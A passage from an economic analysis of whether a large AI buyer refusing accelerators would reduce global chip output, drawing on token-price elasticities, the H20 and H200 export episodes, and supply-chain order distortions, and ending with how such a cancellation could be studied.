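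Lisk (2026), a New York University study, used weekly OpenRouter data and found an average price elasticity of about 0.78. That figure includes customers switching between products, though hardly any switched between open-source and proprietary models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that proprietary models handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter while costing six times as much on average as open-source models. Their data covered less than 1% of the market, so it may not represent large companies that buy directly from AI labs.

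Customers may have become more willing to switch since then. Forkast cites a July 2026 CNBC investigation in which Chinese models, many of them cheap, accounted for 46% of the tokens that American businesses used on OpenRouter.

A large discount that summer produced a much stronger response. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI sold two new models, Terra and Luna, at half price through OpenRouter, and three days into the offer it also cut their list prices. Together, the cuts lowered the price customers paid by 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

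But about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other laboratories, and both models were less than three weeks old when the offer began. Their prices doubled when the offer ended, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer. Customers were clearly adopting the models for reasons other than price.

Figures for all paid models have the same problem. Customers used 79% more tokens in November than in October, and the average price fell by 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Attributing all of the growth to the lower price gives an elasticity of about 1.2, but if use would have grown by 40% anyway, the elasticity is about 0.5. The average price can also fall without any price cuts if customers switch to cheaper models.

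### From tokens to accelerators

Chip rents rose that November while token prices fell. This can happen because companies keep getting more tokens from each chip. When OpenAI cut its prices in July, it said it had made its systems more efficient. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that one set of software improvements made the model 20% cheaper to serve. If that means 20% less computing per token, customers must use 25% more tokens to keep the same number of chips busy.

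Chips are also only part of what customers pay for. Suppose chips make up half of a laboratory's cost of serving a model, and that cost is 40% of the price it charges for tokens. If chips become 10% cheaper, the laboratory's cost falls by 5%, and passing on the whole saving would reduce the price of tokens by 2%. If the price elasticity of demand for tokens is one, customers would then use about 2% more tokens, and the laboratory would need about 2% more chips. Its elasticity of demand for chips would therefore be only 0.2.

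For a company that sells tokens at cost, the same calculation gives an elasticity of 0.5. Both figures are too low if cheaper chips also lead companies to run larger models or let models reason for longer, since each answer then needs more computing. They also leave out demand from fixed research budgets, which has an elasticity of one.

A short-run elasticity between about 0.2 and 1 therefore seems plausible for accelerators, but this is a rough judgement, and none of these studies measured the elasticity for accelerators. It could be higher over several years. A low elasticity would make refusal more effective in a market without a queue, but the elasticity makes no difference while buyers are queuing at a fixed price.

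### Who would take the chips?

Other AI laboratories are the most likely to take chips that are already running. SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites because of mismatched chips and delays in moving data. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic rented the data centre for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX's AI business had reportedly used less than half of its Memphis data centre's computing capacity in 2025. AI development may speed up if chips move from a company that leaves them idle to one that uses them.

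Money limits how much computing capacity a laboratory can buy. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity it has promised, which SpaceX expects to do in December 2026. Anthropic can afford more capacity only if its revenue keeps growing or investors cover the difference.

Hyperscalers can more easily afford higher prices. Google rents from SpaceX even though it designs its own chips, and Meta is keeping some older data centres running longer because it cannot get new servers quickly enough. Electricity is more likely to limit them. A hyperscaler with no data-centre space that has power cannot install another company's undelivered accelerators, but it can rent chips that are already running in someone else's building.

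Smaller cloud companies depend more on lenders. The October fall in their shares probably made it harder for some of them to raise money, and many need a customer's commitment before they can borrow. Lenders were still funding the industry, though. Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres.

Chinese companies want more advanced chips too. In October, 384 H200 servers disappeared from one Chinese rental channel within about a week, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000*. Its price conversions imply eight chips per server, or about 3,000 in total. The rent for one batch works out to about $3.30 per chip per hour, roughly half the late-November price that TMTPost's figures imply. The contracts may differ, but this comparison doesn't suggest that Chinese buyers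 were outbidding everyone else.

Export rules also limit what Chinese buyers can get. When sales of H200s to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia switched the TSMC capacity for those chips to Vera Rubin, which American companies had already ordered.

Software can limit who takes a particular chip. A company that has written its programs for Nvidia's GPUs would need time to adapt them to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. If a buyer gave up its chips, other companies would therefore probably take Nvidia chips faster than TPUs or Trainium chips.

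These limits make a buyer harder to replace the more chips it gives up. If Anthropic gave up a few thousand running Nvidia GPUs, several companies could take them. If a hyperscaler cancelled orders for a tenth of the world's new accelerators, there might be no single buyer with enough money and electricity to take them all, and sellers would have to divide them among many.

### Do better models raise what buyers will pay?

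Patel argues that demand for chips will keep growing because better models earn more from the same amount of computing. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, he estimates the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries. He says this is 15 times the spot price, but it is about ten times the $2.74 an hour recorded in October.

Patel points out that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, while laboratories' computing capacity has been growing threefold. Revenue per unit of computing has therefore roughly tripled each year. Better models are probably part of the reason, but laboratories can also earn more from their chips by moving them from research to serving paying customers, and Patel thinks they have been doing so.

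The $250,000 figure assumes that software engineers' work stays as valuable when millions of AI systems can do it. Patel compares this to skilled immigration, which economists generally believe does not lower wages in the long run. He admits that the comparison may fail if the new workers arrive too quickly. One of his readers adds that many jobs depend on slow physical steps. AI can speed up the design of a drug, for example, but people still have to test it on patients.

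Customers don't always pay for the best model, either. Demirer and colleagues found that at least 90% of tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025 came from models well below the most capable one available. Patel expects this to change if computing becomes very expensive, because a weaker model that uses more tokens per task would then waste costly chips.

Another objection is competition from cheap models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. This threatens laboratories' profits more directly than it threatens chip rents, because the cheap models still have to run on accelerators and lower prices may attract more customers.

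High prices also encourage people to economise. Patel mentions the economist Julian Simon, who won a 1980 bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that a group of metals would become cheaper over the following decade. Patel thinks AI chips are different because factories cannot expand output as easily as mines can. That is true for the next year or two, but companies can still use their existing chips more efficiently, as OpenAI did.

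As models improve, customers are paying more for the best ones and less for ordinary ones. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5, while OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%.

Even if Patel is right, his argument does not always support the claim that someone else will pay the same price. If better models let a company pay more for chips, the company with the best model should be able to pay the most. Suppose it earns $12 an hour from each chip and its nearest competitor earns $8. If the leader stops renting and nobody else with a comparable model is waiting, the chips' owner may have to cut the rent below $8 an hour to find another customer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar models and both wanted more computing power, so if either had refused chips, the other could probably have paid nearly as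 much. If both had refused, the next buyers would probably have earned less from the chips and offered less.

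## What happened when large buyers withdrew in the past?

The largest recent withdrawals happened in China. Since late 2024, Chinese companies have lost access to most HBM and to two Nvidia accelerators, the H20 and the H200. Governments made these decisions, and many of the customers still wanted the goods, so a company's voluntary refusal might turn out differently. But the suppliers still lost a large buyer, as they would if a large company refused to buy.

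### Chinese orders for memory

Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the American export controls. Micron put the global HBM market at $35 billion in 2025. If that was double the 2024 market, worldwide purchases averaged only about $1.5 billion a month in 2024.

Sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew quickly despite the loss of Chinese buyers, because American chip designers bought the supply instead. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent around $20 billion more on HBM in 2025 than in 2024, and that increase is probably larger than the entire HBM market was in 2024.

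The jump in the four designers' share of HBM overstates how sudden the handover was. Chinese stockpiling had lowered their share at the end of 2024, and the packaging shortage in early 2025 kept them from immediately turning all the extra memory into finished accelerators.

The handover is still good evidence that suppliers can replace a large customer while demand is surging. It is weaker evidence about future capacity, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron might have expanded faster if they had also kept their Chinese customers, and nobody can observe what they would have built.

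### A chip made for one country

Nvidia had more trouble replacing the buyers of the H20, a weak accelerator it made for China. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200's computing performance at 13 times the H20's.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export H20s to China. NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold H20s and for purchases it had already promised to make. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, before the rule changed. The US government began granting licences that summer, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from using the chips, and Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under the licences.

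Few customers outside China wanted the chip. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia sold some of its H20 stock elsewhere, for a benefit of $180 million, which is 4% of the charge.

The charge does not show how many H20s went unused, because part of it covered components and capacity that Nvidia had ordered, some of which suppliers could have used for other products. Nvidia's data-centre revenue still rose by 10% that quarter, to $39.1 billion. Most of the loss was on goods already too specialised to sell to anyone else.

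Google and Amazon also order AI chips of their own design. Few other companies could install finished TPUs that Google refused. If Google cancelled before TSMC started making the wafers, TSMC could use them for other chips instead. Refusing custom chips after they are made might therefore remove more computing power in the first year than cancelling the order before production starts.

### Hundreds of thousands of chips in storage

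The H200 is a far better chip than the H20. By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, nearly three times the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock. The US government formally approved exports that month. In the same week, Chinese authorities told customs officers to keep H200s out and told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Business Day's *China blocks Nvidia's H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026).

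An American official told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

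CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November. Another source said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

This stockpile is evidence against the idea that another user always takes a refused AI chip. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says two million H200s have about as much computing power as one laboratory the size of OpenAI. The chips in Hong Kong would therefore have about 30% of such a laboratory's computing power. At $3.30 per chip per hour, roughly what one Chinese rental channel charged in October, they could bring in about $17 billion a year before costs, though renting out so many at once would lower the price.

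Buyers outside China had largely moved on to newer chips. IFP cites recorded sales of 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Yet the H200s already in data centres stayed in use, and the median price of renting one on demand rose during 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00. A shortage of data-centre space with power could explain both trends, since a cloud company has good reason to fill a new building with the newest chips it can get while keeping the old ones already installed elsewhere.

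The owners of unsold H200s also had a reason to wait, because Chinese customers would pay many times what the chips had cost to make. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 imply that each H200 in its stock had cost about $3,500 to make. CNA reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, when the official price of the chip alone was about $27,000.

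Prices like these exist because Chinese companies still want H200s and Beijing is keeping the chips out. If the companies had lost interest, the owners of the stock would have had little reason to hold it and would probably have offered it elsewhere at a discount. A company that refuses to buy accelerators does not stop anyone else from buying them, so the chips it would have bought are much less likely to end up in a warehouse.

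Some of the Chinese demand also moved to other chips. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Beijing wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors, but Chinese factories could replace only part of the imports it was blocking. IFP estimates that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

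### Capacity that Nvidia had not yet used

Nvidia could redirect its manufacturing capacity more easily than its finished chips. It made about 250,000 new H200s for China in early 2026, then stopped in March. Tanna, writing for Reuters, relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company responded to it. A person familiar with the decision, quoted by CNAS, said Nvidia had to move on to "what it can achieve with certainty".

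If the report is right, Vera Rubin took the place of the H200 and no capacity stood idle. But the switch was probably not a direct swap, because the H200 uses a 4-nanometre process and Vera Rubin a 3-nanometre one. TSMC says the two processes share 85–90% of their tools, so it can convert production lines if it plans in advance. The chips also use different generations of HBM. Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in mid-March that H200 production was restarting. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC has said how many wafers were switched to Vera Rubin in the meantime.

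IFP's clearest example is Nvidia's H200 and newer B200 chips, because both use the same kind of memory stack and Nvidia decides which chip gets it. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight.

| Use of 600,000 memory stacks | Accelerators | Computing power, measured in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B200 | 75,000 | about 170,000 |

If memory is the only limit, losing a customer for H200s can reduce the number of accelerators by a quarter and still raise total computing power by 70%. A company that refused to buy older chips could therefore speed up AI development. IFP presents these figures as the largest possible trade-off because they are based on a fixed memory supply.

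By the same calculation, the memory in the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 would have been enough for almost 190,000 B200s. Some of those H200s may now be in Hong Kong. If so, American customers lost computing power that nobody else has gained.

Chen reported in September that TSMC had similarly changed how it divides advanced capacity among its other customers because large customers had changed their orders. Amazon's chip unit, according to Chen, had received more of the 3-nanometre supply.

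Losing sales in China has not made Nvidia plan for a smaller business. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and its forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026). Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion over the six months to late October (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to memory contracts lasting several years.

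The Chinese orders for two million H200s were worth about $54 billion, and Nvidia's commitments grew by five times that amount in six months. Growth this large would hide a moderate effect. Nvidia might have committed to several per cent more if the Chinese market had been open to it, and its accounts would look much the same.

### Do chips for China come out of American supply?

American policymakers have argued about the reverse question, whether a new group of buyers leaves fewer chips for everyone else. The answer depends on how much output can change.

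CNAS calls the present allocation of chips "zero-sum", meaning that China's gain is America's loss. CNAS includes older chips such as the H200 in this claim because they need the same wafers, memory and packaging as newer ones. It treats output as fixed in the near term but expects market forces to increase supply after several years.

IFP treats finished chips and new production separately. By its definition, selling the existing stock to China would take supply from Americans if even one American buyer wanted the chips at the Chinese price. IFP found only weak public evidence of this. Chinese buyers were offering about $27,000 per chip, less than the American online price of $30,000–34,000. But large American customers negotiate private discounts and might already have been able to pay less than $27,000.

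The stockpile in Hong Kong fits IFP's doubts. Hundreds of thousands of H200s stayed in storage through a severe shortage, which suggests that American companies were not eager to buy them on the terms available. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Nvidia offered those companies a lower price.

For new production, IFP thinks Americans would almost certainly lose out, for the reason CNAS gives. Some customers were reportedly offering TSMC double its usual price for wafers. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so most of the capacity China gave up would probably serve American users. IFP regards the March switch to Vera Rubin as direct evidence of this.

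US export rules address the same concern. An applicant for a licence must certify that its exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. IFP connects this condition to earlier proposals in Congress to put American customers first, including the GAIN AI Act. The rule also limits exports of each chip to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks faithful enforcement would probably block most or all exports to China.

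Nvidia denies that its sales to China deprive American customers. In February it received a licence to ship small amounts of H200s. Under the rule, the licence required a certificate that the shipments would not deprive American customers.

If Nvidia means that factories can fill Chinese orders without making anyone else wait, then supply is flexible, and a buyer's refusal would reduce output. But Nvidia's denial could be true even if supply is fixed, because it might be selling stock that Americans do not want or getting extra capacity from companies outside AI. IFP considers the possibility that H200 production takes manufacturing capacity from Apple, which would hurt people who buy iPhones and Macs. A refusal would then return wafers to Apple and leave the world with fewer accelerators.

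In December 2025, TechInsights took a similar view to CNAS. It expected Chinese buyers to compete directly with existing customers, and thought Nvidia might raise its prices enough to cover the US government's 25% charge on the sales. Such an increase would happen only if chipmakers couldn't expand output much, since otherwise they would meet the new demand mostly by making more chips. If Nvidia kept its quoted prices fixed, as Huang said it does, the new demand would lengthen the queue instead.

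Both sides have an interest in the answer. CNAS wants to restrict sales to China, IFP wrote its report to help officials put American buyers first, and Nvidia makes money from exporting chips. Nvidia's reported decision in March is more informative than any of their arguments, because it suggests that the company had another use for the capacity as soon as the Chinese orders became doubtful. But the decision does not show how much capacity suppliers will build for 2029.

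### Chips that were already running

It is easier to find a new user for an AI chip that is already running than for one that hasn't been installed. When Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1, the number of chips stayed the same, but their use passed from a company that had more than it could use to one that was turning customers away.

In November, SpaceX was reportedly offering other customers about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic might stop renting in 2027. At the time, 12 times as many H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Unlike those chips, SpaceX's come with a building, power and cooling, and customers can rent them without Beijing's permission.

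Colossus 1 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a cloud company cancels accelerators before delivery.

### Carmakers in 2020 and memory makers in 2023

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers and consumer-electronics companies cancelled chip orders because they expected a downturn, according to CNAS. By the time the economy recovered, chip manufacturers had given that capacity to other customers. Carmakers left vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and the car industry lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021.

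The chips in cars are mostly much simpler than AI accelerators, but an AI company that gave up its allocation for a year could have the same difficulty getting it back. A refusal meant to be temporary might then reduce the company's computing power for longer than it intended, with little effect on the industry's total.

During the shortage, customers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough chips. Chipmakers responded to the shortage by expanding too much, which left them with unused capacity and large losses.

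The memory slump that followed did reduce investment. CNAS says memory makers were losing money in 2023 and 2024 and cut their spending on new plants. Their capital expenditure was below its 2022 level in both years. A new plant takes years to build, so the effect on supply lasted longer than the slump. IFP reports that by December 2025, Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. The growth of AI caused some of that shortfall, and CNAS does not estimate how much more memory there would have been without the cuts.

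These cases differ mainly in whether suppliers still had enough profitable orders after the customer left. HBM makers could replace their Chinese customers in 2025 because American designers wanted nearly everything they produced. Memory makers in 2023 were selling at a loss, so another order at the same price would not have justified a new plant. One AI company's refusal in late 2026 would be much more like the 2025 case, because memory makers are sold out and earning very high margins. It would take a far larger fall in orders to return them to their 2023 position.

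Past cancellations can affect what suppliers build, even when many buyers are waiting. CNAS says the losses from overbuilding after the pandemic are one reason chipmakers have been slow to expand for AI. TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real.

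## What evidence would show which case holds?

The past withdrawals are consistent with three different accounts of what happens when a large buyer refuses AI chips:

- Full displacement: other buyers take every declined accelerator, both this year and later. The output effect stays at zero.
- Partial displacement: suppliers make fewer accelerators within about a year, and other buyers take only some of the declined ones.
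- A delayed fall: other buyers take everything at first, but suppliers build less new capacity, so output is lower from about the third year.

A refusal could also reduce output both within the year and later.

Under full displacement, the seller would find another customer within weeks, and suppliers would go ahead with every plant they had planned. Under partial displacement, unsold stock would build up, or factories would switch some lines to phone chips and ordinary memory. Under a delayed fall, the seller would still find other customers within weeks for the first year or two, but suppliers would trim their building plans and order fewer machines during that time.

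The table gives the predictions for a company that cancels a tenth of a year's accelerators. Each entry is relative to what would have happened without the cancellation, so "lower" can mean that something grew more slowly.

| Indicator | Full displacement | Partial displacement | Delayed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to resell the allocation | Weeks | Months, and some stays unsold | Weeks |
| Wafer starts for accelerators | Same | Lower within two or three quarters | Same at first, lower from about year three |
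| Supplier inventories | Same | Higher | Same |
| Delivery times | Shorter, but a queue remains | Little or no queue | Shorter at first, then longer again |
| Premiums for extra capacity | Smaller | Gone | Smaller at first, then larger again |
| Rental prices | Lower, and they stay lower | Slightly lower | Lower at first, then they recover |
| Investment plans and equipment orders | Same | Same or lower | Lower within about a year |

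A fall in rental prices shows that demand has fallen, but it is easy to misread because prices fall furthest when the number of chips hasn't changed and owners have to rent the same chips to fewer customers. In the earlier formula, the price fell by 11% when supply was fixed and by only 3% when it was elastic.

Memory prices have the same limitation. They may track demand closely, but production changes much more slowly. Billy Leung, an investment strategist quoted in The Business Times' *Memory titans test AI demand while bubble fears transfix markets*, calls memory "the best real-time read on AI demand". In The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026), the analyst Jim Handy says that if hyperscalers cut their spending, memory makers' gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters, while production levels depend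 on demand projections made two years earlier.

Total wafer starts would not show whether production had switched from accelerators to phone chips, and such a switch could be large. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for smartphones to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

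### What outsiders can see at the end of 2026

| Indicator | How often figures appear | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resell the allocation | Never | Probably short |
| Wafer starts | Never, but TSMC reports revenue monthly | Rising |
| Supplier inventories | Quarterly | Large stock of H200s meant for China |
| Delivery times | Occasional press reports | Very long for some chips |
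| Premiums for extra capacity | Occasional press reports | Some customers still expect to pay them |
| Rental prices | Daily | Well above January, mixed in November |
| Investment plans and equipment orders | Quarterly | Rising |

Nvidia decides privately who gets its chips. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang watches the process closely and that questions are growing about a possible glut in 2027. The closest public substitute for resale time is how quickly cloud companies sell their capacity. Nebius held an auction in October. Its chief revenue officer said prices per megawatt were still rising and that he expected to sell all the capacity due to open in 2027, as Ko reports in *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. His forecast is weaker evidence than the auction because he has capacity to sell.

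TSMC's monthly revenue is a poor substitute for wafer starts. XTB's *TSMC reports the lowest revenue growth in more than a year* (2025) describes a month when the factories were full but revenue grew by only 16.9% in Taiwanese dollars, or 22.6% in US dollars. The quarterly figures are more informative because TSMC breaks them down by process generation. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports that TSMC forecasts revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion for the last quarter of 2026, 14% above the previous quarter at the midpoint. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives direct estimates of wafer, packaging and memory use, but they stop at the end of 2025 and are less reliable for single quarters than for whole years.

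In November 2025, XTB also reported that some customers were paying TSMC up to twice the standard rate for priority, and that about 10% of production was sold this way. The premiums TrendForce reported for 2027 suggest that customers still expect to have to pay extra.

Chip rents are easier to follow now that S&P Global Energy has launched daily US price assessments for four Nvidia models. A single week's change is weak evidence, however, because rents for different models can move in opposite directions. EconoTimes reported that B200 rents rose 4.7% in the last full week of November while B300 rents fell 5.7%.

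Investment plans are the most useful public indicators because full displacement and a delayed fall would first differ there. Besides TSMC's capital expenditure, outsiders can follow Nvidia's supply commitments. Of the $390 billion total, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following financial year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later, according to Tom's Hardware. If Nvidia expected to lose a customer for good, it could reduce the later amounts long before its output changed. So far it is adding to them. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, for capacity that will open in 2027 and 2028.

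A lower TSMC forecast would not necessarily mean that AI companies were ordering less. C.C. Wei said in October that TSMC was being cautious in its planning for 2027, according to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026), but he was talking about weak demand for consumer electronics.

### Why order books can mislead

Order books can be badly wrong during a shortage, though they look like a better guide than any of these. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, explain that when a manufacturer fills the same fraction of every order, customers have a reason to order more than they need.

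Suppose ten customers each need 20 accelerators from a factory that makes 100. If they order only what they need, each receives ten. If all of them double their orders, the factory can fill only a quarter of each order, so each still receives ten. Total orders have risen from 200 to 400, and the apparent shortage has tripled from 100 to 300. If the factory later doubles its output, it meets everyone's real needs and customers cancel the other 200 orders.

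Customers may also order the same goods from several suppliers, take whichever delivery comes first and cancel the rest. Computer makers did this with memory chips in the 1980s, when they expected a shortage and their orders shot up even though they were not using more memory. When Hewlett-Packard stopped rationing one of its printers, many resellers likewise cancelled orders, and the unneeded stock and capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

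Nvidia says it fills orders in the sequence they arrive. In theory this removes the reason to exaggerate, since customers will eventually receive, and have to pay for, everything they order. But Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, found that customers may still hoard by ordering goods they want before they need them. They studied a Chinese supermarket chain whose warehouse filled orders from 73 stores in sequence. When the warehouse was running low on a product, stores were 31% more likely to order it on a given day. This hoarding added between 6% and 19% to the researchers' measures of how much more shipments varied than sales.

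Accelerators are harder to hoard than detergent because they cost far more, lose value as newer models arrive and earn nothing without a powered data centre. An AI company has more to gain from booking early and cancelling later than from stockpiling, if its contract allows cancellation.

Such distortions are usually smaller than the famous examples suggest. Bray and Mendelson (2012) found in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* that the extra variability in companies' orders to their suppliers averaged 15.8% of the total variability in demand, and that this average had fallen by a third since before 1995. These averages cover ordinary years as well as shortages.

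A supplier that mistakes inflated orders for real demand can lose a lot of money. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001. Erica Plambeck, a Stanford researcher quoted by MHL News, said Cisco had failed to allow for duplicate orders in its backlog, so it expected high demand to continue after the technology economy had begun to slow. She said Intel and other semiconductor companies had the same problem. Her study with Mor Armony shows that a manufacturer that misjudges demand in this way can build too little capacity as well as too much.

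By November 2026, Chinese companies had ordered about six million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. The orders were worth about $70 billion, or about 60% of Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter. The customers expected to receive around 1% of the chips within four months. Outsiders can't tell how many of the orders are real, but the wait is so long that a customer could cancel a million chips without leaving Nvidia short of orders.

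Estimates of TSMC's shortage also vary too much to be measuring the same thing. According to Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, Wei said early in 2026 that the company's most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. In July an analyst put demand at 30–50% above supply. TSMC's output did not grow nearly enough in between to explain the difference. Wei's figure may include everything customers asked for, and the analyst's only what investors thought customers would pay for.

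The memory suppliers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now ask who the end user is and whether the order is genuine, according to La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026). Many large customers have also signed multi-year contracts, often with prepayments and minimum prices, as tportal's *U ovu industriju ulažu se bilijuni, ali svi strahuju od istog scenarija* reports. These terms make a false order expensive. Electricity regulators also have to work out which requests are genuine. In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, mostly because of data centres, and TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* says the regulator wants to charge applicants a commitment fee.

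Cancelling a duplicate order would not reduce chip output, however elastic supply is, because nobody was going to use those chips. Anyone studying a cancellation therefore has to establish that the buyer intended to use the chips. Good signs would be a prepayment, a finished data centre with power, and no matching order elsewhere.

### How to study a cancellation

The quantity to estimate is:

output effect = (output expected without the cancellation − actual output) / accelerators the buyer would have received

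The bottom line uses the number of chips the buyer would have received, because in a shortage this may be much lower than the number it ordered.

The cancellation should be a surprise, because suppliers who saw it coming will already have changed their plans. It should also have a cause that doesn't affect other buyers. If a company stops buying because AI is earning too little, its rivals may cut their orders for the same reason, and researchers would wrongly attribute the whole fall in orders to the first company. A company that stops for its own reasons, such as a safety policy, would be better to study.

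Nvidia's reported halt of server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026 shows how hard it is to find an event that isolates the effect of buyers refusing chips. The halt was sudden and potentially large. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, although those chips need not all have stayed in the region. Researchers could trace how soon the servers reach other customers. But the halt came from the seller rather than the buyers. Demand was also changing at the same time, because a new American rule gave data centres in the region 90 days to get a licence if they wanted to keep renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

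Comparing a supplier that lost an order with one that did not is misleading if customers move between them. Suppose a buyer cancels its memory order with SK Hynix, and another company leaves Micron to take its place. Micron's sales fall and SK Hynix's don't, so the cancellation appears to have helped SK Hynix. To measure the effect on output, it is better to compare all suppliers' total output with forecasts made just before news of the cancellation. For investment, researchers can check whether the suppliers that expected to sell most to the departing buyer cut their investment plans most. They would still need to count the machines that ASML and other toolmakers deliver to the whole industry, in case another chipmaker took the ones that a supplier gave up.

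Accelerators sold in the first two months or so after a buyer cancels would already have had their logic, memory and packaging at the time of the cancellation, so a short-run study should measure output from about the third month to the twelfth. Investment plans could change at any of the next four quarterly announcements. Packaging capacity might respond first, since *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. New chip plants would not add output until the third or fourth year.

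TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2% above the top of a forecast it had made three months earlier. If the typical error in forecasting accelerator output over six months is 3%, the smallest change that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standards, is about 2.8 times that error, or 8.4% of output.

| Buyer's share of output | Smallest output effect that one cancellation would reliably reveal |
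|---|---|
| 2% | None, even if nobody took any of the chips |
| 10% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.28 |

Four separate cancellations by buyers with a 10% share each would halve the threshold to 0.42, if their forecasting errors were unrelated. The output effects that seem plausible within a year, 0.1 or 0.2, would still be too small to detect.

Forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. TSMC's expectations for its 2026 revenue rose by about 11% in nine months. If the typical error over three years were 15%, output would have to fall by 42% before a study could reliably attribute the fall to a cancellation. Evidence about individual projects would be more useful, such as a supplier saying that it delayed a particular plant because it lost a customer.

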